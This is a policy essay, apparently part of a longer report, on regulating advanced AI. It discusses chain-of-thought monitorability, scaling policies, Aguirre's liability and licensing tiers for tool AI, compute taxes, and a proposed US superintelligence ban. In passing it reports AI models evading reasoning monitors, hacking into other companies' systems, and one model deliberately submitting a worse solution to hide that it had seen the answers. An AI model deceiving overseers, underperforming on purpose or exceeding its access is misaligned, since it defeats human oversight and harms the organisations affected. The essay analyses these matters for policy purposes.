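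Training might also reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets out a training objective meant to make reasoning easier to monitor. It is difficult to reward informative reasoning without teaching the model to write whatever satisfies the monitor.

### Larger models in the same loop

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the safest route might be to keep using a model such as GPT-4 and give it better tools and a longer memory. Developers have improved the tools and memory, but they have kept improving the models too. For example, OpenAI powers "dots", its always-on agents, with Astra, which was the most capable model it had broadly released.

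OpenAI says that in its coding tool, Codex, Astra keeps notes when a job grows too long for the model to process at once, and can search earlier parts of the work. This is much like the memory file in Smallville. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Using a stronger model made the agent both better and faster, so companies have little commercial reason to limit the model's capability.

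The two development paths have therefore merged. A law that favoured language agents in general would favour the most powerful systems on the market. To favour agents built on smaller models, it would also have to limit the model's size or training compute, and better algorithms would make that limit outdated, as they would any other.

There is still a good reason to prefer a weaker model. If reasoning is most faithful when the model needs it, a model that must work through a problem in writing gives overseers more to read. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that, without any written reasoning, Astra can do mathematical tasks about ten times longer than its predecessors could, although it may have seen some of the test problems in training. Stronger models can skip more of the written reasoning, so an agent built on one may be harder to supervise even if it uses the same program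 and files.

### Raising compute in small steps

An iterated path can also mean scaling up in small steps. A rule of this kind would set no fixed limit on model size, but it would bar developers from training a model much larger than the last one tested. If each model is only slightly more capable than the one before, its dangers should be similar to its predecessor's and easier to foresee.

Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It committed to testing for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms), even in the middle of a training run, and every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic loosened the timing, requiring a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of other improvements. It has revised the policy several times since. California's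 SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but does not set a maximum step.

A fourfold step would not slow the leading companies much unless the tests took a long time or developers had to stop when a model failed. If their training compute grows fivefold a year, they take about ten months to increase it fourfold. If better algorithms add another threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year and a fourfold step takes about six months, so tests would be due roughly twice a year.

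Estimates of algorithmic progress also differ so widely that two companies could apply the same rule to the same model and disagree about whether a test was due. A small increase in compute does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. The rate at which the model could control its reasoning almost quadrupled between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra.

### What a regulator could require

The easiest requirement to justify is that developers measure and publish how readable and faithful their models' reasoning is, and let auditors see the reasoning itself. Auditors do not always get that access. Apollo Research had to compare Astra with GPT-5.5 because it could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought. Requiring a minimum score would be riskier than requiring reporting, because developers might train their models to meet it, which could make the reasoning more readable without making it more faithful.

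A regulator could also limit hidden reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a report in The Information that Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which the model processes the same text several times before writing more. This lets it do more reasoning without writing anything down. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the longest chain of calculations in the company's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

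An inspector with access to the model's design could check compliance with a limit on that number. The rule would be non-neutral and would target the danger unusually directly, because overseers have little to read when a model reasons at length without writing. But OpenAI says that design changes did not cause Astra's decline. If so, the limit would have done little to prevent it. Its main value would be to stop a much larger loss later.

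Companies may be reluctant to limit hidden reasoning if it makes their models better. *Astra is hard to monitor* therefore argues for a shared commitment, backed by rules if necessary. It quotes OpenAI employees who also want companies to agree on limits. Pachocki would go further and turn voluntary safety policies into "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI has promised not to let monitoring get worse beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well, but has not said what the limit is.

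Finally, a regulator could limit how far each new model may go beyond the last. A limit on the increase in compute is easy to apply before training, but compute is a poor predictor of how the next model will behave. Limiting the change in test results, for example by ruling out a large fall in the monitor's success rate, addresses the danger more directly but is possible only once the model exists. The regulator could cap the increase in compute and also bar the company from using a model internally until it passes the tests. OpenAI already requires its Astra models to pass alignment tests before its own staff can use them, so the second rule would make one company's existing practice a legal requirement.

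## Liability, taxes and subsidies that favour tool AI

A government that wants fewer powerful general agents can make narrower systems more profitable instead of banning the general ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed a plan that starts this way in his March 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. Companies would pay for more of the harm their most dangerous systems cause. Licences would follow, and caps on computation would stop the largest projects outright.

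Aguirre wants companies to build tool AI, meaning AI that stays controllable because it lacks at least one of high autonomy, high generality and high capability. Tool AI can still be dangerous, and in Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* he compares it to a chainsaw, and AI with all three properties to a pet tiger.

### Autonomy, generality and capability

A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks with little human oversight, as a self-driving car does. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks, including some that its developer did not train it for. It has strong capability, which Aguirre calls intelligence, if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. GPT-4 is general but neither autonomous nor expert by the definitions in Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*.

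In the *How to not build AGI* chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre argues that the most acute risks come from systems that are strong in all three respects. Such a system could do most of what a person can do, faster and in many copies. This combination is a better proxy for loss of control than training compute, because an enormous weather model could not escape human control. It is a worse proxy for misuse, because a narrow, passive system with expert knowledge of viruses could help a terrorist. Aguirre would make an exception to regulate such a system more strictly.

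The overlap is also harder to measure than compute, because an inspector can count operations but has to judge how much human oversight is "significant". The plan therefore brings back the borderline cases that Linford warned about.

### Liability as a price

Someone harmed by an AI system in the United States must usually show that a company was careless. For systems in the triple overlap, Aguirre would impose strict liability, under which the company pays even if it took every precaution. American courts already apply this standard to explosives and wild animals. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any company responsible for creating or hosting the system, and the companies would then divide the cost among themselves. Executives could face personal penalties for gross negligence, including criminal penalties in the worst cases.

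A company would keep the ordinary, fault-based standard if its system qualified for any of five safe harbours:

- It uses less computation than a set limit, at least ten times lower than the caps.
- It is weak, meaning below expert level at its intended tasks.
- It is narrow, with a fixed and limited set of tasks.
- It is passive, meaning it can do little without direct human involvement.
- Its developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable.

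A developer would only need to supply credible estimates to use the computation safe harbour. For the other safe harbours, it would have to write a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets the condition, and get approval from an agency or accredited auditor.

The effect of liability on a company's choices depends on how much the company expects to pay. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, and victims could prove carelessness one time in five. The company expects to pay $20 million a year under the fault-based standard and $100 million under strict liability. If a narrow product would earn $50 million a year less than the agent, the extra $80 million makes the company switch. If the difference is $2 billion, the company will build the agent and pay for the damage, which is a reasonable outcome when money can repair it.

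Liability works much less well for catastrophes. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage. If the yearly chance of such a disaster is one in a thousand, the expected damage is $1 billion but the expected payment is only $50 million. If humanity went extinct, the company would pay nothing. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong tool for preventing large-scale harm. He proposes it mainly because legislators could act quickly, without waiting for detailed standards or a new agency. He would also let judges halt projects that clearly endanger the public.

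The computation safe harbour is a weak point because, with the caps Aguirre suggests, it could cover any model trained with up to 10^26 FLOP. R1 took about 4 × 10^24, so a company could build a fairly strong general agent by similar methods and avoid strict liability without submitting a safety case. Better algorithms would make the models that fit under the cap stronger every year. Distillation would not help a company qualify, since Aguirre also counts the larger model's compute.

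### Licences and caps

Aguirre expects regulation to take over from liability as governments set up agencies. The strictness of the rules would depend mostly on how many of the three properties a system has:

| Tier | System | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strong in none of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirement | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
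| 2 | Strong in two | Registration | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| 3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm, plus controls such as a kill switch |
| 4 | Above either compute cap | Banned | Banned |

The caps would start at 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for running a system. The training cap is a thousand times higher than the draft treaty's. Aguirre chose it because it was larger than any training run at the time, but rough estimates put the training of Claude Mythos at or slightly above it. The cap was meant to block future systems, but governments that adopted it today might have to withdraw an existing one.

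The running cap is much looser. A model of V3's size performs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations per token, so a single connected system running at 10^20 operations a second could produce about 1.4 billion tokens a second. That is enough for more than 13 million copies of an agent, each writing 100 tokens a second. The cap could stop a vast collective of agents from advancing rapidly towards superintelligence, but it would hardly affect a business that runs a few thousand. Aguirre thinks both caps are unlikely to prevent AGI unless governments set them quite low.

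To enforce the caps, Aguirre wants chip makers to build in locks that stop a large cluster from working unless an authority keeps renewing its permission. He says current chips contain the hardware for a first version. Barnett and colleagues were less optimistic about devices built into chips.

### AlphaFold and an always-on agent

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. It does this better than any person but does nothing else, and it runs only when a scientist gives it a sequence. An explainer from the Future of Life Institute (2025) puts it in tier 1, which would let DeepMind train it without telling anyone. Because AlphaFold is narrow and passive, a drug company that lost money on a wrong prediction would have to prove that DeepMind had been careless.

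OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra, would almost certainly fall in tier 3 because they work for long periods on many kinds of task, some at expert level. OpenAI would need approval for its safety plan before training the model, and could release the agents only after guaranteeing a limit on the risk of major harm. No company can currently give that guarantee for a model as hard to monitor as Astra. The licensing requirement would therefore in effect ban the agents that worry Aguirre most until researchers find better ways to prove safety.

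The Future of Life Institute version was stricter still, requiring a mathematical proof that a tier 3 system would never resist being switched off. Programmers can prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody can yet produce such a proof for a large neural network.

Until the licences existed, OpenAI could sell the agents but would face strict liability. The plan would also cover accidents during development, which the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out. If the plan had applied when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face could have claimed its losses without having to prove that OpenAI's test environment was badly designed.

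### How a temporary subsidy can have lasting effects

Making agents more expensive helps most if it also changes what researchers work on. The standard economic account of how this happens comes from climate policy. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes its goods from a "dirty" input, such as energy from coal, and a "clean" one, such as solar power. Scientists in the model choose to improve whichever technology is more profitable to work on.

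Scientists profit more from improving an input if its price is high, its market is large, or its technology is already advanced, which gives them earlier inventions to build on. When the two inputs are good substitutes, the dirty input's larger market and more advanced technology outweigh the effect of price, so scientists keep improving it. This enlarges its market and attracts more scientists.

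If scientists are equally likely to succeed with either technology, the model's result is roughly:

clean research profit ÷ dirty research profit = (clean productivity ÷ dirty productivity)^((1 − α)(ε − 1))

Here α is the share of production that comes from machines, and ε is the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 3 means that when the dirty input becomes 1% more expensive relative to the clean one, buyers use about 3% more of the clean input relative to the dirty one.

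If α is a third, ε is 3 and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology, clean research earns only 40% as much as dirty research. A subsidy that adds just over 150% to its profits would persuade scientists to switch. If they then improve clean technology by 10% a year, it catches up in about seven years. After that, clean research is more profitable and the government can end the subsidy.

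If the government waits until clean technology is only a quarter as productive as dirty technology, it needs a subsidy of more than 500% for about 15 years.

Whether a temporary policy is enough depends on the elasticity:

| How well the inputs substitute | Elasticity | With α at one third | What prevents disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong substitutes | At least 1 ÷ (1 − α) | 1.5 or more | A temporary subsidy, if the environment starts in good enough condition |
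| Weak substitutes | Between 1 and 1 ÷ (1 − α) | 1 to 1.5 | A permanent policy |
| Complements | Below 1 | Below 1 | An end to long-run growth |

A temporary subsidy fails when clean and dirty inputs are weak substitutes, because cheap clean energy makes the whole economy richer, and a richer economy also uses more of the dirty input.

Acemoglu and colleagues recommend taxing pollution to reduce current emissions and subsidising clean research to change future technology. A government that relied on the tax alone for both purposes would have to set it so high that it damaged the economy unnecessarily.

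### Is narrow AI a close enough substitute?

Applying this to AI means treating narrow systems as the clean input and general agents as the dirty one. The result depends on an elasticity that none of the work described here has measured for AI.

For some tasks, narrow systems work better than general ones. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures better than a general chatbot does. Aguirre points out that systems for recognising speech, playing games and making scientific predictions already exceed human ability while using far less computation than the largest general models. He argues that people could get almost everything they want from AI with narrow systems, though he concedes that cures for diseases would take longer.

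Narrow systems are poor substitutes for general ones when a customer has many small and varied tasks. Suppose a company has 100 such tasks, and automating each would save it $50,000 a year. If a narrow system costs $200,000 a year per task, the company will not buy any. A general agent that handles all 100 would cost $1 million a year and save $5 million. Most office work is probably more like this than like protein chemistry.

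Narrow and general systems can also be complements. An agent is more useful to a drug company if it can call AlphaFold, so better narrow systems raise the demand for agents. In the model, a temporary subsidy has no lasting effect on what scientists study when the technologies are complements.

The model also assumes that progress in clean technology does not improve dirty technology. Better solar panels do not improve coal plants, but faster chips and better training methods help both narrow and general AI. A subsidy for narrow applications could therefore end up funding general research.

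The risk of losing control of an AI system also differs from global warming. Warming depends on total emissions, so moving nine-tenths of production to clean energy removes most of the problem. If a single general system could escape human control, moving nine-tenths of developers to narrow AI would still leave the rest able to build it, though it would reduce the number of attempts and probably slow the leading developers. A government that fears one catastrophic system therefore needs a licence or a ban as well as price incentives, and Aguirre's plan ends up combining them. Price incentives suit harms that build up gradually, such as job losses and fraud.

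### Adopting slowly while the harms are unknown

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In their model, any sector can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one. If a disaster comes, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. People do not know whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes them more confident that it isn't.

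In their example, the initial chance that the technology will prove disastrous is 20%, and a disaster would take 20 years to appear on average. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives:

chance after t years without disaster = 0.2 × e^(−0.05t) ÷ (0.2 × e^(−0.05t) + 0.8)

After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a disaster would do damage worth one to five times a sector's output, and that half the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to start with the sectors where damage would be smallest and speed up adoption later. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%.

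In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly, for two reasons. The model assumes that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth makes being stuck with it worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay matters little by comparison. The result reverses when the damage is smaller than the technology's benefits.

Private companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A tax could correct this if it equalled:

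chance of disaster × yearly rate of arrival × chance of being stuck × damage the company does not bear ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate, 4% in the example, is the yearly rate at which people value future output less than present output. If a disaster in a sector would do damage worth four times the sector's output, and the company would bear half of that damage, the initial tax at 2.6% growth is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 2 ÷ 0.014, or about 70% of the sector's output. At 3.8% growth, it is 500%. No tax authority can forecast growth well enough to choose between these figures, so the model is better evidence for caution than for any particular tax rate.

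Acemoglu and Lensman's work also supports rules about use more than rules about development. They show that a uniform tax cannot change which sectors adopt a technology first. If social media companies profit from AI that spreads disinformation, they may adopt it early even though society would be better off if they waited. A government could instead let sectors where AI would do little damage adopt it freely, and keep other sectors from using it until it has proved fairly safe.

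General AI is harder for a government to admit one sector at a time, because the same model can work in a school, a bank and a power station. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026) report in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together had billions of monthly users by late 2025, only three years after ChatGPT appeared. A preference for narrow systems would make this sector-by-sector approach easier.

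Acemoglu and Lensman assume in their model that people learn about the danger at the same speed however many sectors adopt the technology, but early use might reveal problems sooner or make a disaster more likely. A tax on adoption also does nothing about harm that a system causes before its developer sells it.

### A tax on training compute

A government could also tax compute directly. At the rental prices used earlier for compute thresholds, the final run costs about $17 million at 10^25 FLOP. A 50% tax would therefore come to about 85 cents for every 10^18 FLOP:

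| Training | Compute | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| Main stage of R1's reinforcement learning | Less than 10^22 FLOP | Less than $8,500 |
| V3's pretraining | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | $2.8 million |
| A run at the American threshold | 10^26 FLOP | $85 million |
| A run at Aguirre's cap | 10^27 FLOP | $850 million |

Such a tax has some advantages over a threshold. It rises smoothly, so a developer gains nothing by stopping just short of a cutoff. It would also price the electricity used in training fairly accurately, since more computation generally takes more power.

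The tax would correspond poorly to how dangerous a system is. Developers would pay the same tax on a weather model and a hacking agent trained with the same compute. The cheapest step in the table turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model, and a developer would hardly notice the tax on it. The tax would not cover inference. It would also reward more efficient algorithms, which save electricity but make dangerous abilities cheaper to develop.

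A 50% tax on compute would not slow the largest developers much either. A company with a fixed budget would buy a third less compute, which would raise its model's error by only about 2% according to the early scaling law. The government would need a 900% tax to make the same company cut its compute tenfold.

Carbon taxes avoid most of these problems because they charge for the pollutant itself. They are technology-neutral, since a power company can lower its tax by any method that emits less carbon. The closest AI equivalent would be a tax on how dangerous a system is, which nobody knows how to measure.

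Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, make a broader case for AI taxes. Besides discouraging harm, taxes can compensate the people who bear it and pay for regulators, which are often underfunded. Tax offices already know how to audit companies. The US Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority, while other bills often need a larger one to overcome a filibuster. But Faivre and Cen warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes, and that it is hard to separate AI from other computing. Virginia has approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. It avoids the need to separate AI from other computing because it taxes the electricity used for both.

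Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, prefer a percentage tax on the price of tokens a company sells, with the revenue going to the country where the customer lives. They want it to replace the income taxes that governments lose if AI takes over people's jobs, and they favour it over a FLOP tax partly because it would disturb AI development less. That makes it a poor way to steer development. The tax would fall more heavily on agents than on simple chatbots because agents write far more tokens, but Irwin and colleagues would exempt sales to businesses that use the tokens in their own products and services.

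### Buying and funding narrower systems

In the directed technical change model, scientists follow the larger market, and governments can enlarge a market by buying from it. Ghosh and colleagues propose that public bodies favour task-specific AI when they buy systems for government offices, schools and hospitals. Suppliers would have to show how their systems reach results and make those systems fit the way staff already work. Research funders would support efficient open models that communities can adapt, instead of rewarding size and generality. Ghosh and colleagues also want public computing centres, because a few companies would stay just as powerful if specialised systems ran on their machines.

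Ghosh and colleagues have different reasons from Aguirre's. They worry mainly that chatbots give one confident answer where a search engine would show several sources, that people who rely on chatbots lose skills, and that data centres burden poor communities. A task-specific tool leaves users to define the problem and judge the result, which could plausibly preserve their skills. But Ghosh and colleagues say the long-term effects of chatbots still need study.

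To favour tool AI in Aguirre's sense, purchasing rules would have to cover the underlying model as well as the user interface. Ghosh and colleagues praise Google's NotebookLM, which answers from documents the user supplies and cites them, and Anthropic's Claude Design, which lets the user edit a design directly. Both products run on general models. A hospital that bought such products would give its staff more control, but it would also pay the developers of the general models.

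Mistakes in purchasing rules do limited harm. If a narrow system disappoints, a public hospital can buy a different one the next year, and private customers are free to ignore the government's choice. That freedom also limits the rules' effect, since public bodies are only some of the customers.

Research funding is easier to aim at work that companies neglect. Aguirre wants an American "Apollo project" to develop secure chips, rewrite existing software so that programmers can prove it is secure, and find ways to prove that an AI system has a working off switch. Public money could also go to Scientist AI. Most of this work would be useful whether or not superintelligence is close, so a government could pay for it without accepting the rest of Aguirre's plan.

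### Turning tools into agents

Customers who want agents may build them from tools by putting a passive question-answering model in a loop, as they could with Scientist AI, and many would have good reason to. If a tool that needs constant supervision saves a company $50,000 a year and an agent doing the same work saves $100,000, the company will pay up to $50,000 a year more for the agent. Liability or taxes must add at least that much to the agent's price before the company will choose the tool, and the amount grows as agents improve.

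Aguirre partly answers this with definitions in the appendixes. A system counts as autonomous if someone could "easily" make it carry out long tasks alone, and as passive only if it would remain passive after modest modification. The Future of Life Institute explainer did not include this wording, and it placed OpenAI's o3 in tier 2 as a general and capable model that lacked autonomy. Under Aguirre's later definition, o3 probably belongs in tier 3, since turning it into an agent takes little work.

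The wording closes the loophole but removes much of what the plan was supposed to leave open. Aguirre hopes that people will benefit from smart, general "oracles" that answer questions but do not act. If any expert general model can easily be turned into an agent, hardly any oracle qualifies as passive. The remaining tools are either fairly weak or narrow, like AlphaFold, which only predicts protein shapes even when run in a loop.

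Strict liability would at least give developers a reason to prevent conversion. Aguirre would apply it to companies that create or host models rather than their users, so a developer would be liable for harm caused by an agent that its customer had assembled. A company that runs a model on its own computers could respond by limiting automated use or watching for loops, but it could do neither once people had downloaded the model. Aguirre would therefore give open models no exemption and assume that users will remove any safeguard they can. This would make releasing a capable general model for download very risky for its developer.

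### Can officials choose well?

Maxwell and Bourreau's warning that regulators choose technologies badly applies to subsidies as much as to bans. The best evidence comes from clean energy, because governments have spent decades trying to redirect research there.

Inventors respond to prices, without officials having to know which inventions will work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite work by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins, who found that air conditioners mostly became cheaper while energy prices were stable and became more energy-efficient after oil prices jumped. Popp found that energy prices had a similar effect on patents for energy-saving inventions between 1970 and 1994.

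Researchers agree less about which policy is best. *Induced Effect of Environmental Regulation on Green Innovation* cites one analysis in which taxes and subsidies redirect research only above a certain level, which suggests that a small subsidy for narrow AI might have no effect. It also cites a model in which research subsidies work less well than carbon taxes when patents last a long time. This complicates AI policy, because a research subsidy is much easier to design than an AI equivalent of a carbon tax.

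Governments have a mixed record of backing individual companies. The US government guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker that went bankrupt in 2011. Another federal programme lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid it early. Support for solar power as a whole worked much better, and the price of panels fell by about 90% during the 2010s after Germany, China and other countries subsidised them. Officials did not need to know which manufacturer would succeed, and competition pushed the price down.

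This is a reason to support narrow AI as a class rather than particular developers. But buyers switched to solar power as soon as the price was right because their lights work the same way whether the electricity comes from coal or the sun. Narrow AI lacks that advantage, since a company with 100 small tasks would immediately notice the difference between a general agent and a narrow system.

Governments can also support the wrong class of technology and then find it hard to stop. The United States has required fuel companies to use biofuels, mostly ethanol from maize, since 2005. Researchers still disagree about whether this ethanol reduces emissions, but maize farmers defend the requirement. Companies that depended on subsidies for narrow AI would likewise defend them, so legislators should set an end date when they create the subsidies.

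## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538). Unlike liability and taxes, which would still let a company build a powerful general agent if it was willing to pay, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and outlaw any system that showed one of six warning signs. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

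Most of these bans depend on what a system can do, regardless of how its developer built it. The exception is one warning sign, the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Banning systems with that ability would close off a development path called recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Leading companies have already started down this path, so the bill's exact wording could determine whether their current models are legal.

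### What would count as superintelligence

Researchers usually reserve the word "superintelligence" for AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all cognitive tasks. The first definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, is broader. It includes any system whose abilities "match or exceed" human ones across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

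Because a system only has to match people, this definition is closer to the usual meaning of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, the day the sponsors announced their plans, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, the permanent ban might cover a product that people already use. That depends on whether the law compares a model with a typical adult or with an expert in each field, which the summary does not specify.

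The second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. This is closer to the danger the sponsors fear, but evaluators cannot safely give a system the chance to prove that it has such an ability, as Cohen and colleagues argued about long-term planning agents. "Undermining" is also much weaker than "overthrowing". A system that ran a successful disinformation campaign might undermine the government without coming close to disempowering humanity.

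### The precursors

The bill would also ban systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen writes in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the bill lists six of these and bans any system with even one. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth is probably the ability to resist a shutdown command, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists among the dangerous abilities the bill would ban.

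The act would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of these traits, even for use inside a company. The ban on possession could also apply to people who have downloaded an open model, and the ban on funding could apply to investors.

Five of the six precursors are fairly neutral between development paths. A company cannot escape the ban on hacking ability by using a smaller training run or more inference compute, so these rules avoid the main weakness of compute thresholds. But a company might not discover that it had broken this law until it tested the finished model, whereas it can plan a training run to stay under a compute cap.

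The research precursor also describes an ability, though the danger comes from how a company uses it. A model does no direct harm by designing better training methods, but the sponsors fear the models that would follow it. The bill would therefore treat two routes to the same improvement differently. Human researchers could still look for a better algorithm, subject to the pause on advanced AI, but a company could not keep an AI system capable of doing most of that work for them.

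### The pause, the department and the penalties

For advanced systems that are neither superintelligent nor precursors, the pause would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set up its rules and its process for reviewing models. The pause would then in effect become a licensing scheme. Developers would have to submit plans before building a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, Roll Call reports.

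| Type of system | What the bill would do | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, by either definition | Ban development and deployment | Destroy it under federal supervision |
| System with a precursor | Ban development, possession, funding and deployment | Possibly remove the ability under federal supervision |
| Other advanced AI | Pause development, then require approval | Wait for the rules, then apply |

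The scope of the pause depends on what "advanced" means, which Sanders and Casar do not define in their summary. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, as in S. 2938, the pause would not cover a model like DeepSeek's R1. The precursor ban might still cover it, because that ban has no minimum size.

New federal agencies take time to produce rules. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened in July 2011, a year after Congress created it, and its main mortgage rules took effect in January 2014. If a Department of Artificial Intelligence took as long, a temporary pause would last more than three years. Congress could shorten the pause by writing interim standards into the law or by letting an existing agency review models in the meantime.

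The department would also monitor leading systems throughout their development and use, with advice from a board of experts. It would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, though this may be impractical for the research precursor, because the skills that let a model improve AI training are mostly programming, mathematics and planning experiments, which customers also want for other work.

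People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means the state dissolves the company.

### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research

The best public evidence on the research precursor comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit. METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it free access to their models. From August to October 2026, a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) says in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team spent 11 weeks studying internal data about models, staffing and training compute, and interviewed about 15 employees.

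METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

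METR's estimate applies mainly to well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may have been slower. The size of the acceleration also depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claim that matters most for the bill, that AI caused most of the acceleration.

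Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's findings that the work of individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts this algorithmic speedup at two to three times, allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate.

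Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from the compute they use for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, which means that:

speed-up in algorithms = √(speed-up in labour × increase in experiment compute)

If AI provides no extra experiment compute, the labour speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or roughly four to nine times. Each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, so Cotra guesses that the figure today is about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The calculation is rough, but it shows how far apart reasonable measures of "acceleration" can be:

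| What a regulator might measure | Speed-up at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Overall progress, METR's lowest analysis | 1.1 times |
| Overall progress, including other companies' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall progress, counting only the 80% METR attributes to AI | About 1.8 times |
| Overall progress, METR's main estimate | About 2 times |
| Researchers' labour, Cotra's estimate | About 10 times |

### Would Claude be illegal?

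Under the research precursor, the legality of the Claude models Anthropic uses internally depends first on the word "greatly". The same evidence includes a tenfold increase in researchers' productivity, which a court could reasonably call great, and a 10% increase in the company's progress, which it could reasonably call small. Congress could avoid this dispute by specifying a measure and a numerical threshold in the bill.

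The word "automate" is a separate problem because it could cover all of the research or only part of it. The sponsors said in September that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Reason concludes that, by that account, the bill would outlaw the leading laboratories' models. But Chan and Huamani report that, as METR understands it, AI cannot yet make major contributions to the key stages of training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers see early signs that it soon will. Claude would probably remain legal if "automate" means doing the whole job without people. If doing part of the job is enough, Claude would be illegal, and so might much older software that tests thousands of training settings automatically.

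The word "capacity" also matters, because what a model can do depends on how much computation its owner gives it. The AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says companies use their own models with roughly 10,000 times more compute than the public does. The same Claude model might speed up research greatly at Anthropic and hardly at all on a small company's budget. A ban based on capacity would apply in both cases, and also to a hospital that used the model only to summarise patients' notes.

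Claude could also break the law in other ways. The sponsors say that Anthropic, like OpenAI and Meta, has acknowledged cases of its AI hacking into other companies' systems. Claude Mythos once deliberately submitted a worse solution to hide that it had seen the answers, which looks like a capacity to deceive. The Act's deception precursor may cover nearly every language model, since even weak ones can write a convincing lie when a user asks. The ban on systems that modify their own functions is harder to apply, because a language agent can change its behaviour by rewriting its notes while its parameters stay fixed.

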